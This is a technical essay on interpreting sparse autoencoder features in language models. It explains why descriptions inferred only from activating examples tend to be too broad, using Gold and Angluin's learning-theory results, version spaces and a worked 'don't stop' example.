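# What can be learned about a feature from positive examples alone

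## Describing a feature from the inputs that activate it

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a neural network respond to and how they shape its output. Much of this work concerns *features*. A feature is a unit or direction inside the network whose activation, a single number, researchers can measure on any input. In a language model, one feature might activate on the names of months and another on misspelled words. These roles emerge in training, so researchers have to discover them afterwards, usually by collecting texts that activate the feature and looking for what those texts have in common.

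The texts that activate a feature are positive examples. They show where the feature activates but not where it doesn't, so several descriptions may fit them equally well. Learning theorists and linguists faced the same problem much earlier, when they asked how anyone could learn a rule from correct examples alone. For features, the problem matters in practice because researchers rely on the descriptions when they audit or edit a model.

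### Features and sparse autoencoders

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows a feature to be any function that turns an input into one number, such as a single neuron or a weighted combination of neurons. Single neurons were the obvious place to start, but they are hard to describe because one neuron often activates on several unrelated kinds of text. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) attributes this to models storing a vast number of concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons.

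A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes the vector of activations h at one layer of the model and rewrites it as a few active features out of a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction inside the model. In the basic design, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction of h, the second penalises activation, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the activation penalty and kept only the k largest entries of z, setting the rest to zero.

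An SAE's features come without labels, because nothing in the training objective refers to meaning, and there are far too many for people to label by hand. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, an early demonstration from 2023, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical range at 16,384 to 262,144 features per SAE, with under 1% of them active on a given input. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

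### The labelling pipeline

The standard method is to have language models label features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced it at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 and then score its own descriptions, and OpenAI released the results for all 307,200 neurons. Others soon applied the method to SAE features, and most evaluations of SAE interpretability still rely on it, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026).

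Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used open-source version. They ran the model over a corpus of 10 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and recorded where each feature activated. For each feature they selected 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens, marked the activating tokens, and listed the activation strengths after each snippet. They gave the snippets to a language model, the explainer, and asked it to briefly summarise the pattern they shared. For example, one feature activated on "will return", "forced to retreat" and "circle back", and its description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Another model, the scorer, tested the description on other texts. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing the descriptions would cost about $200 per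 million features.

Versions of the pipeline differ in which snippets the explainer receives. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 excerpts through the model and kept the 20 with the highest activations. One labelling method on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, likewise uses the top activating tokens and the text around them. Paulo and colleagues sampled more widely across activation strengths, which changes how broad the descriptions are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two approaches, using up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of non-zero activations. In all these versions, the explainer receives only text that activates the feature.

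Three scores are in common use:

- **Simulation scoring.** A language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.
- **Detection scoring.** A language model reads the description and judges, for each of several whole texts, whether the feature activates anywhere in it. The score measures how well these judgements separate activating texts from non-activating ones.
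- **Fuzzing scoring.** A language model reads the description and a set of texts with certain tokens marked, some of them deliberately the wrong tokens. The score measures how well it tells the correctly marked texts from the others.

All three can be lenient towards descriptions that cover too much.

A newer method, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), inserts a feature's direction into a language model and fine-tunes that model to describe the direction in words, with no activating text in the prompt. Its training targets, however, were Neuronpedia descriptions, which explainers had inferred from top-activating texts, so positive examples still indirectly determine what counts as a correct description.

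### A description as a classifier

To check whether a description is correct, we need to know what it implies. In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source pipeline, proposed treating a description as a classifier that predicts whether the feature activates on a given text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues had already made this idea exact in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They identify a description with the set of strings it picks out, and read it as the claim that the neuron activates on every string in that set and no others.

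In casual use, people accept "activates on the word 'stop'" as a description of a feature that activates on only some occurrences of the word. Used as a classifier, the description predicts activation on every "stop", so it is wrong about each one on which the feature does not activate.

Let D be the set of inputs that a description covers and A the set of inputs that activate the feature. The usual measures of error are then

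precision = |D ∩ A| / |D|

recall = |D ∩ A| / |A|

where the bars count members. Precision is the share of covered inputs that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating inputs that the description covers. A too broad description covers inputs outside A and loses precision, while a too narrow one misses inputs inside A and loses recall. A description can fail in both ways at once.

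Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between precision and recall with a neuron that activates on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Dog" has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.67, since it misses the cat. "Animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. Only "pet" is perfect on both. With only activating inputs, one can measure recall but not precision, and so cannot tell "pet" from "animal".

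Deciding which inputs a phrase covers takes some interpretation. Huang and colleagues point out that readers may differ on whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. Some of the apparent error in a description can come from this kind of vagueness, which more examples of the feature's behaviour will not remove unless the wording also changes.

### The problem stated formally

Let X be the set of all possible inputs, here contexts of 32 tokens. Let f(x) be the activation of the feature on the input x; since a feature has a separate activation at every token, take the largest value in the context. Choose a threshold t. The activating set is

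A = {x : f(x) > t}

and a positive example is any x known to lie in A. A negative example is any x known to lie outside it. The describer, human or machine, chooses from a description class H, the set of descriptions it is able to consider, each identified with the inputs it covers. The question is then: **when do examples drawn from A determine which member of H equals A?**

The researcher chooses the threshold. Huang and colleagues set it at zero, so any activation counts. A higher threshold keeps only the stronger responses and gives a smaller set of inputs A, for which a different description may be correct. Two people can therefore disagree about a feature simply because they have different thresholds in mind. An explainer that sees only the strongest examples is in effect using a high threshold.

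The class H is harder to specify. It is explicit for a program that searches a fixed list of patterns, but nobody can write it out for a language model writing English. H also has to contain A, or no amount of evidence will lead to a correct description. OpenAI acknowledged at the outset that some neurons may behave in ways too complex for any short description. Other features have a simple role only in the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. If a description of such a feature fails, that is little evidence of the value of positive examples. The question above is most interesting when H contains a correct description and the describer only has to find it.

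### A feature that fires on "stop"

Leo Gao was the first to notice that the descriptions generated for the GPT-2 neurons that Bills and colleagues studied tended to be too broad. He also found the one that became known as the "don't stop" neuron. Gao and colleagues later wrote that it activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but that a description covering every "stop" still scores highly. EleutherAI retold the case with a slight change, as a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". We use that tidier version here.

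Real features come close to the one in the example. Neuronpedia lists a feature in GPT-2 small, from an SAE on the eighth layer, with labels written by two different models. One label is "sentences containing the phrase 'doesn't stop there' or variations of it", and the other describes recurring themes of continuation or persistence. These are very different claims about what the feature responds to. Another feature, from an early layer, is labeled "instances of the word 'stop' in various contexts". That label may well be right for that feature, but it would be badly wrong for the one in the example.

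Suppose that H contains just five descriptions:

- D1: "stop" after "don't"
- D2: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (the true description)
- D3: "stop" after any negated auxiliary, such as "can't" or "didn't" as well
- D4: any "stop"
- D5: any text

They are nested, each covering everything the previous one does and more. Suppose also that the corpus has 10 million tokens, cut into 312,500 contexts of 32 tokens. The counts below are invented for illustration, and precision and recall are calculated from them, with A equal to D2.

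| Description | Contexts covered | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| D1: after "don't" | 120 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| D2: after "don't" or "won't" | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D3: after any negated auxiliary | 500 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| D4: any "stop" | 5,000 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| D5: any text | 312,500 | 0.00064 | 1.00 |

The feature activates in 200 of 312,500 contexts, or 0.064%. This is consistent with real SAEs, where Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data.

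If the describer sees only positive examples, a single context with "won't stop" rules out D1, which does not cover it. No positive example can rule out the broader descriptions D3, D4 and D5, because every context that activates the feature contains "stop" after a negated auxiliary and so fits all three. The describer could read all 200 activating contexts in the corpus without finding one that contradicts "any text".

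People would still dismiss D5 at once, and most would hesitate over D4. If the feature activated on any "stop", it would be hard to believe that all 200 examples were negated by coincidence. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about how the examples were chosen, which can't be checked from the examples alone. It also gets weaker as the rival descriptions become more similar. Choosing between D2 and D3 depends entirely on whether the absence of "can't stop" is informative, and "can't stop" was a positive example for the neuron that Gao found.

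### Selected positives and available negatives

The usual pipeline departs from this simple picture because it uses only the top-activating examples from A. Suppose the feature activates more strongly after "don't" than after "won't". The corpus has 120 "don't stop" contexts, so the 20 strongest examples could all contain "don't". D1 would then fit every example, and the describer could reasonably choose it even though it misses 40% of A. A random sample of 20 from A would almost certainly include "won't stop". No sample of positive examples can rule out a description that is too broad, and a strongly selected sample may also fail to rule out one that is too narrow.

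Negative examples would contradict a description that is too broad, and they are easy to get because anyone who can run the model can measure the feature on any text. In the illustration, the same pass over the corpus that found 200 activating contexts also found 312,300 on which the feature stayed at or below the threshold. Of these, 4,800 contain "stop", and any one of them is enough to eliminate D4 and D5. Eliminating D3 as well takes one of the 300 in which "stop" follows some other negated auxiliary. Instead of searching for one, a researcher could type "I can't stop" and read off the activation, whereas a child learning a language or an archaeologist with a box of inscriptions cannot test examples in this way.

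The pipeline developed around positives because a feature that is inactive on more than 99.9% of text gives an explainer very little to work with on a random page. Atkinson and Feucht note that Bills and colleagues got better descriptions from highly activating excerpts than from random ones. This is a good reason to include positives, but it doesn't justify leaving out well-chosen negatives. OpenAI's 2023 work already included an alternative that raised scores. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 then revised its description.

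Using positives alone is therefore a choice, and researchers often collect negatives but don't use them to write the description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, tests each description against up to 50 random inactive texts, and in a harder version against inactive texts on which a similar feature fires, but gives the explainer none of these texts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), rates a label as weakly supported if the only evidence for it is selected activating examples. Moderate support requires correct predictions on unseen positives and negatives. For the strongest grade, the description must also survive counterexamples and hard negatives, which are texts much like "I can't stop".

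## Which classes of descriptions positive examples can identify

An explainer that reads only activating contexts faces a problem that E. Mark Gold described in 1967. Gold asked how a child or a machine could learn a language from examples of correct sentences, without being told which sentences are wrong. His discouraging results may at first have put people off the subject, according to a survey by Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. Later work showed that whether positive examples are enough depends heavily on the description class. They are enough for some classes but not for others that look only slightly larger.

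### Gold's model

In the model, a language is a set of strings, and learning it means finding a description that covers exactly that set. The strings need not be sentences, as Johnson (2004) explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, so they can be the contexts that activate a feature. The learner starts with a class of descriptions H, which includes the target. For a feature, the target is the activating set A. The learner receives an endless stream of examples and guesses a description after each one.

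Gold compared two kinds of stream. A *text* shows every member of the target at least once, in any order and with any repetitions, and shows nothing else. An *informant* shows every possible input, each with a label for whether it belongs to the target. (To keep the two senses of "text" apart, a piece of writing fed to the model is a "context" in what follows.)

A learner identifies a target *in the limit* if, on every text for that target, its guesses change only finitely many times and end on a correct description. It identifies the class H if it does this for every member of H. The learner doesn't have to signal that it has finished, and there is no bound on how long it can take.

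Under this definition, any single language is trivial to learn, because a learner that always guesses it will be right. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a class overlap. An infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence is easy to learn, however complicated each language is, because the first example identifies the language. Johnson found that writers in cognitive science often misread the definition and take Gold to have shown that languages with complicated grammars are unlearnable.

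Some classes with a lot of overlap are easy too, such as the class of all finite sets of contexts. The learner can guess the set of contexts it has seen so far. Every member of a finite target eventually appears, and once they all have, the guess is correct and never changes.

### Gold's impossibility theorem

Gold proved that no learner can identify that class from text once one infinite set L is added to it. In the proof, an adversary chooses each example based on the learner's guesses so far. Let x₁, x₂, x₃, … be the members of L, and suppose that the learner can identify every finite set.

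1. The adversary shows x₁ over and over until the learner guesses {x₁}. This has to happen at some point, because x₁ repeated forever is a text for {x₁}.
2. The adversary then shows x₂ over and over until the learner guesses {x₁, x₂}. This has to happen as well, because the stream so far, followed by x₂ forever, is a text for {x₁, x₂}.
3. The adversary goes on in the same way with x₃, x₄ and every later member of L.

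The finished stream contains every member of L and nothing else, so it is a text for L. But the learner guesses a finite set infinitely many times while reading it, so its guesses never settle on L. The learner can avoid this only if, at some stage, it never guesses {x₁, …, xₙ} however often xₙ is repeated. In that case, it fails on that finite set. Every learner therefore fails on some member of the class.

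Johnson points out that the sets need not be finite. The same argument works for any endless chain of sets, each strictly inside the next, together with their union. Lange and colleagues apply the theorem to regular languages, the sets of strings that regular expressions can define. These include every finite set and many infinite ones, so positive examples cannot identify the class. The same limit applies to features described by unrestricted regular expressions.

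The proof places no limit on the learner's memory, computing power or built-in preferences. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children could treat the absence of an expected sentence as evidence against it. An explainer might similarly notice that "can't stop" never appears among a feature's positive examples. Johnson replies that a learner with such a rule is still a learner in Gold's sense, so it fails on these classes too. The rule may work well on a smaller class.

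An informant largely removes this difficulty. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the modern form of the result that every countable class is identifiable from an informant. The learner lists the descriptions and always guesses the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong description disagrees with the target on some input, which the informant eventually shows. Only finitely many wrong descriptions come before the first correct one, so the guesses eventually settle on it.

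English phrases form a countable class, provided that each has a fixed meaning, so in principle a single learner could identify any of them from positive and negative examples. This assumes unlimited computing power. Gold showed that, even with negative examples, no program can identify every language whose membership a program can decide. With a text, which contains only positive examples, a learner that tries descriptions in order can get stuck. If a description that is too broad comes before the correct one, every example agrees with it and the learner never moves on. Lange and colleagues write that an overgeneralized hypothesis "cannot be detected from text".

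### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify from text. Her condition concerns a *tell-tale set*. A finite set T is a tell-tale set for a description D in H if

1. D covers every member of T, and
2. no description in H that is strictly narrower than D also covers every member of T.

Angluin proved that, with a qualification about computability, H is identifiable from text if and only if every description in it has a tell-tale set. The tell-tale set for a description D makes it safe to guess D by showing that no narrower description in H fits the examples. It doesn't have to rule out broader descriptions, because no positive example of D could do that.

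Tell-tale sets are sufficient because the learner can again work through a list of the descriptions. After each example, it guesses the first description that covers everything seen so far and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. The correct description, A, meets both conditions from some point on. The learner eventually passes over any wrong description B that comes before A. If B misses part of A, an example outside B eventually appears. If B is too broad, A is strictly narrower than B, so by definition A cannot contain all of B's tell-tale set, and some member of that set never appears.

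Conversely, suppose a learner succeeds on every description in the class. Then for each description D, some finite sequence of examples from D leads the learner to guess D, and no further examples from D change that guess. Otherwise, one could keep adding examples that change the guess, while also including every member of D, and produce a text for D on which the guesses never settle. The examples in this finite sequence form a tell-tale set. If a strictly narrower description N in the class covered all of them, a text for N could begin with the same sequence. Every later example would also belong to D, so the learner would keep guessing D and fail on N.

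Every finite subset of the infinite set L is itself a member of the class and is strictly narrower than L, so L has no tell-tale set, and Gold's theorem follows.

However, a computer program needs some way to find the tell-tale sets. Angluin showed that a procedure that lists each set's members is enough, even if nobody can tell when the list is complete. The learner works with the part listed so far, so it sometimes guesses too early and too broadly. Lange and Zeugmann later showed that, for some classes, any program that succeeds on every target must sometimes guess too broadly, even if only temporarily.

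### Templates, gaps and alternatives

Angluin also found a simpler condition that guarantees a tell-tale set for every description in a class, which saves checking them one by one. The condition, called *finite thickness*, is that each input is covered by only finitely many descriptions in the class. If a description D covers an input x, then only finitely many narrower descriptions also cover x. Each of these misses some input that D covers. One such input for each, together with x, forms a tell-tale set for D.

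For example, Angluin's pattern languages have finite thickness. A pattern is a string of fixed symbols and variables, in which each variable stands for any non-empty string but has the same value wherever it recurs. With words as symbols, the pattern "don't X stop" covers "don't ever stop" and "don't you dare stop". Every variable fills at least one place, so no pattern is longer than a string it covers. A given string therefore fits only finitely many patterns, apart from renaming the variables.

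Small changes to the rules can make an identifiable class unidentifiable. If variables may also be empty, so that "don't X stop" covers "don't stop", arbitrarily long patterns can fit a short string. It was an open question for many years whether these extended patterns were identifiable, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that they are not for alphabets of certain sizes. Lange and colleagues describe a similar effect in simple regular expressions that allow only sequence and repetition. That class is identifiable if "repeat" means at least once, but if it means zero or more times, the class is identifiable only when the alphabet has a single symbol.

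Many features need a description with alternatives, such as "months, or 'stop' after a negation". If the basic descriptions have finite thickness, descriptions that join up to k of them with "or" are identifiable for any fixed k. Without a limit on k, this can fail. Lange and colleagues give the example of a class containing the set of all strings and each single string. The class has finite thickness, but joining any number of its members with "or" produces every finite set as well as the infinite set of all strings, and Gold showed that such a class cannot be identified from positive examples.

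### The narrowest description that fits

The five descriptions of the "stop" feature pass Angluin's test. Each description's tell-tale set needs only one context, provided that context contains no other "stop" that a narrower description covers.

| Description | A tell-tale set | Narrower descriptions it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| D1: after "don't" | any one "don't stop" context | none exist |
| D2: after "don't" or "won't" | one "won't stop" context | D1 |
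| D3: after any negated auxiliary | one "can't stop" context | D1, D2 |
| D4: any "stop" | one "bus stop" context | D1, D2, D3 |
| D5: any text | one context without "stop" | D1, D2, D3, D4 |

The learner can always guess the narrowest description that fits every example so far. When A is D2, it guesses D1 while it has seen only "don't stop", switches to D2 at the first "won't stop", and never changes again. If the feature also activated on "can't stop", the learner would end on D3.

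No positive example can rule out D3, D4 or D5, which continue to fit every example. The learner succeeds anyway because it guesses these broad descriptions only when the examples require it. Linguists call this policy the *subset principle*, and it works here because it suits this class of descriptions. The explainers whose output Leo Gao examined evidently did not follow it, since their descriptions tended to be too broad.

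The policy also works for any finite class, even if its members are not nested. There may then be several narrowest descriptions at first, and the learner can guess any of them. The examples eventually rule out every description that misses part of A. This leaves only A and descriptions broader than A, so A is the narrowest.

### What this means for features

In theory, positive examples are enough to identify a feature. They can identify the whole class of descriptions of at most 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, because that class is finite, with about 10⁸⁰ members. The number of inputs is also finite, with about 10¹⁵⁰ contexts of 32 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But identification in the limit is a much weaker guarantee than it appears to be, so a researcher would need to be careful about relying on it.

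The learner can never confirm that it has finished. After a thousand contexts with "don't stop" and "won't stop", the next could contain "can't stop". Johnson shows that almost no class can be identified if the learner has to be right after a fixed number of examples. If two descriptions overlap, the first n examples can all come from the overlap, whatever n is, so whichever description the learner picks, the other could be the correct one. How much a finite sample can establish depends on how the examples arise.

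The guarantee also requires that every positive example, or at least a tell-tale set, eventually appears. A corpus may not meet this condition. If "won't stop" is missing from the corpus, the narrowest-first learner stays on D1 forever.

Selecting the strongest activations changes the target. If only "don't stop" contexts are strong enough to be selected, the stream is a valid text for D1. A learner that converges to D1 has then correctly identified the set behind the stream but is wrong about A. Further examples selected in the same way will also fit D1, so they can't correct the mistake.

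The other weak point is the description class. People naturally describe features with exceptions, and allowing even one exception can make identification impossible. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) consider the class that contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all the others. In the "stop" example, the corresponding H contains "any 'stop'" and, for every context c containing "stop", "any 'stop' except in c". If there are infinitely many such contexts, "any 'stop'" has no tell-tale set. Any finite set of examples omits some context, and the description that excludes only that context fits the examples just as well and is narrower. An adversary can therefore defeat any learner much as in Gold's proof. It presents examples as if an unseen context were the exception, waits until the learner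 guesses that description, then shows that context and repeats this with another.

The number of contexts is actually finite, so this class does have tell-tale sets, but they are of no practical use. The only tell-tale set for "any 'stop'" is the full set of contexts it covers. The invented corpus has 5,000 of these, and the learner would have to see every one before it could safely guess "any 'stop'". Preferring the narrowest description would work poorly here, because the learner would add exceptions to a rule that has none.

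A length limit excludes long lists of exceptions, but it may also exclude the correct description, since real features might need a few exceptions. The describer wants a class rich enough to contain A, but enriching the class makes it more likely that some description lacks a tell-tale set of practical size. This tradeoff seems to be the theory's main lesson for interpretability, more than the impossibility theorem, whose infinite classes only approximate the real situation.

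Random sampling alone does not remove the obstacle, even though no adversary chooses the contexts in a corpus. Charikar and colleagues recount a result by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas for examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution over the target. If a class is not identifiable in the limit, then for any learner there is some target and some distribution for which the probability of a wrong guess does not fall to zero. Johnson argues that Gold's theorem shows little about how children learn, because the strange streams in its proof may never occur in a normal childhood. The distributions in the newer result may be just as strange, but to do better, the learner needs to assume something about how likely different examples are.

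### Settling for several guesses

In list identification, the learner names k descriptions at each step instead of one, and succeeds if, from some point on, the correct one is always among them. Two guesses are enough for "any 'stop'" with at most one exception. The first guess is always "any 'stop'". For the second, the learner fixes an order for the contexts and guesses "any 'stop'" except in the earliest context that has not yet appeared. If the correct description excludes a context c, every context before c in the order eventually appears but c never does, so the second guess settles on the correct description.

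Charikar and colleagues prove that if the class allows up to k exceptions, the learner needs k + 1 guesses, so no fixed number of guesses is enough when the list of exceptions can be any finite length. They also show that, in general, k guesses suffice exactly when the class splits into k smaller classes, each identifiable with a single guess. For the shortlist of two, the smaller classes are the one containing only "any 'stop'" and the one containing the descriptions with one exception.

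The learner no longer knows which of its k guesses is right. In ordinary classification this would hardly matter, because one could test all k guesses on fresh labelled data and keep the best. Fresh positive examples can't identify the best guess, since "any 'stop'" will fit them whether or not there is an exception. For a feature, a shortlist is still useful to someone who can run the model, because it shows which context to measure.

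### Settling for a good fit

All of the above assumes that H contains a correct description. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, drop this assumption. They let the examples come from any distribution P and ask for a description whose error is as small as any in the class, where

Err(D) = probability that an example drawn from P lies outside D.

If P draws contexts uniformly from A, this error is exactly 1 − recall. In the "stop" example, D1 has an error of 0.40, while D2 through D5 have an error of zero. If some description in the class attains the lowest possible error, a learner can find one with a probability of failure that falls almost exponentially as the number of examples grows. If the descriptions only approach the lowest error without reaching it, learning can be arbitrarily slow.

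Learning is fast because this standard ignores precision. "Any text" satisfies it perfectly, so Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju call the goal weak identification. They also consider a stricter goal, in which no equally good description may be strictly narrower than the chosen one. This excludes D3, D4 and D5, and makes Angluin's condition relevant again. Their learner succeeds if at least one of the best-fitting descriptions has a tell-tale set among the inputs that can occur, and they construct a class for which failure is unavoidable without this requirement.

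Even with the stricter goal, the learner can end up with a description that is too broad. Suppose the feature activates on "don't stop" and "won't stop" only inside quotation marks. Then none of the five descriptions is correct, and the learner will settle on D2, the narrowest one that covers every positive example. If a researcher wrote new contexts to match D2, many of them would not activate the feature.

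### Producing examples instead of naming the set

In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced an easier task, *generation in the limit*. The learner sees a text as before, but has to output a member of the target that has not yet appeared, instead of describing the target. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output is correct. They proved that this is possible for every countable class whose members are all infinite, including the classes that no learner can identify in Gold's model.

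One procedure for generating new inputs from positive examples starts with a list of descriptions. At step n, it takes the first n descriptions and discards any that fail to cover an example seen so far. It then chooses the last remaining description whose inputs are all covered by every remaining description before it, and outputs a new input that the chosen description covers.

Eventually the stream contradicts every description listed before A that misses part of A. The survivors before A then all contain it, so A meets the condition. The chosen description is either A or a later one, which must lie inside A because A is one of the survivors before it. Either way, every input the chosen description covers is a positive example, even though the learner never determines whether that description is A or only a small part of A.

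This is almost trivial in the "stop" example if we ignore the limit on context length, so that each description covers infinitely many contexts. A learner that only writes new contexts with "don't stop" is right from the start, whether A is D1, D2, D3, D4 or D5, and it can stay right forever without learning anything about "won't stop".

A learner can therefore succeed at generation with poor recall, just as it can succeed at weak identification with poor precision. The original algorithm for generation may draw its outputs from smaller and smaller parts of the target, a problem that Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) call mode collapse in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*. Several groups have tried to require breadth as well, but many of their definitions make generation as hard as identification, or nearly so. A more tractable definition lets the learner output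 a whole set at each step and measures the set's density, which is the share of the target it covers. If the target is all whole numbers, the set of even numbers has a density of 1/2.

Memory affects the two tasks differently. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a learner with no memory, which responds only to the current example, can still generate from every countable class of infinite languages, provided that it outputs sets instead of single examples and that no example recurs infinitely often in the stream. The lack of memory limits density more. For an arbitrary class of five descriptions, the best density such a learner can guarantee is 1/6, which it reaches repeatedly but not necessarily at every step. Keeping the most recent examples, however many, does not improve this guarantee. If the learner chooses which examples to keep, one stored example raises the guarantee to 1/3, two raise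 it to 1/2, and three are enough for full density. Their model is far from an explainer reading 40 snippets, but it suggests that choosing the examples may help where a longer run of recent ones does not.

The same restrictions limit identification more than generation. A learner that remembers only its last guess can fail on a class of three languages, although it can always get within finitely many errors of the target if the class is finite. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap when the learner's outputs must barely change if any one example is changed. Generation is still possible for every countable class under this rule, but identification on adversarial streams is impossible if the class contains two infinite languages, one inside the other. This would rule out identification among the nested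 descriptions of the "stop" feature.

Producing new activating inputs is therefore easier than describing the whole activating set A, and success at producing them is weak evidence that an explainer can describe A. If an explainer reads a feature's top contexts and writes ten new ones that all activate the feature, it has found part of A. But all ten might contain the phrase "don't stop", in which case they don't show what else activates the feature.

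## What a finite set of positive examples leaves open

Gold's learners have no limit on the number of examples they see, but an explainer has to write its description after 20 or 40 activating contexts. Several descriptions in H usually still fit those contexts. Learning theory describes exactly which descriptions fit a finite sample and how wrong they can be. High recall is easier to achieve than high precision, because enough random positives make recall high for every fitting description at once. Precision depends on the description class and on which fitting description the explainer picks.

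### Version spaces

The version space is the set of all descriptions in H that agree with the examples seen so far. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, presented a method for keeping track of it and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. A version space can be far too large to list, so the method, candidate elimination, stores only its two edges:

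- **S**, the most specific boundary, contains the descriptions in the version space that have no strictly narrower description alongside them.
- **G**, the most general boundary, contains those that have no strictly broader one.

Everything between the two boundaries is also in the version space. When a positive example arrives, the learner broadens each member of S that doesn't cover it, just enough to cover it, and discards any member of G that doesn't cover it. When a negative example arrives, the learner narrows each member of G that covers it, just enough to exclude it, and discards any member of S that covers it.

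Positive examples can therefore raise S, and they may remove a member of G, but they never replace a member of G with a narrower one. In the "stop" example, G starts as "any text", which covers every context, so no positive example can remove it.

| Positive examples seen | Version space | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | D1 to D5 | D1 | D5 |
| One "don't stop" | D1 to D5 | D1 | D5 |
| One "won't stop" as well | D2 to D5 | D2 | D5 |
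| All 200 contexts in A | D2 to D5 | D2 | D5 |

After two well-chosen contexts, the other 198 change nothing.

### The narrowest guess

In this example S always has a single member, and guessing it is safe. For some other classes, S can have more than one member. Suppose H contains "'stop' after a negation" and "'stop' inside quotation marks" but nothing that combines the two. If every example so far is both negated and quoted, S contains both descriptions, and whichever the learner picks will be too broad if the other is correct.

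The *closure* of a sample is the intersection of all the descriptions in H that are consistent with it, so it contains exactly the inputs that those descriptions all cover. If A is in H, then A is one of those descriptions, so the closure lies inside A. Every input in the closure therefore activates the feature, however few examples the learner has seen. But the closure may not itself be a description in H. In the case above, it is "'stop' after a negation and inside quotation marks", which is not in H.

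A class is *intersection-closed* if the overlap of any two of its descriptions is also in the class. For a finite class, this guarantees that the closure of any sample is in H, as long as some description fits the sample. S then has exactly one member, and the learner can guess it without risking precision. The five "stop" descriptions qualify because they are nested, so the overlap of any two is the narrower one. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) lists richer examples, including linear subspaces and boxes with sides parallel to the axes. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) uses the name "closure algorithm" for always guessing the closure, and cites work by Natarajan from 1987 as an early source. Negative examples don't affect the algorithm's guess. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the same algorithm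 to learn programs that check reasoning when no negative examples are available.

Conjunctions, which join simple conditions with "and", are also intersection-closed. Suppose the describer records four attributes of each word on which the feature activates: whether it is "stop", whether it follows a negated auxiliary, whether it is inside quotation marks, and whether it is in a question. The learner's first guess requires each attribute to be both true and false, which makes eight conditions. No word can meet all eight, so this guess covers no words. The learner then deletes every condition that a positive example violates.

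| Positive example | Conditions left |
|---|---|
| None | All eight |
| "Don't stop now," she said. | "stop", after a negated auxiliary, quoted, not in a question |
| The rain won't stop. | "stop", after a negated auxiliary, not in a question |
| What if it won't stop? | "stop", after a negated auxiliary |

The result is D3, which has a precision of only 0.40. The algorithm worked correctly, but these four attributes can't express D2, so A was never in H. If the describer had also recorded whether the previous word was "don't" or "won't", the same three examples would have led to D2.

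Positive examples alone don't reveal this problem. With both positive and negative examples, we can often detect a badly chosen class because no description in it fits all the data. According to *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a textbook section on candidate elimination at artint.info, the version space can easily become empty in this way. If H contains "any text" and all the examples are positive, the version space is never empty, because that description fits them all.

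Descriptions in formal logic raise the same issue. Gordon Plotkin's thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, showed that any two clauses have a *least general generalisation*, the narrowest clause that covers both, if the learner uses no background knowledge. Roughly, it keeps what the two clauses share and puts a variable wherever they differ. For "don't stop" and "won't stop", this gives "stop" after any word, which is nearly D4. To get something narrower, the learner would need to know that "don't" and "won't" have something in common.

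### Descriptions that use "or"

Conjunctions are poor descriptions of a feature that responds to unrelated things, such as month names and the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "March" and "stop" share few attributes, so the narrowest conjunction that covers both may be close to "any word". The obvious remedy is to let the describer join conditions with "or".

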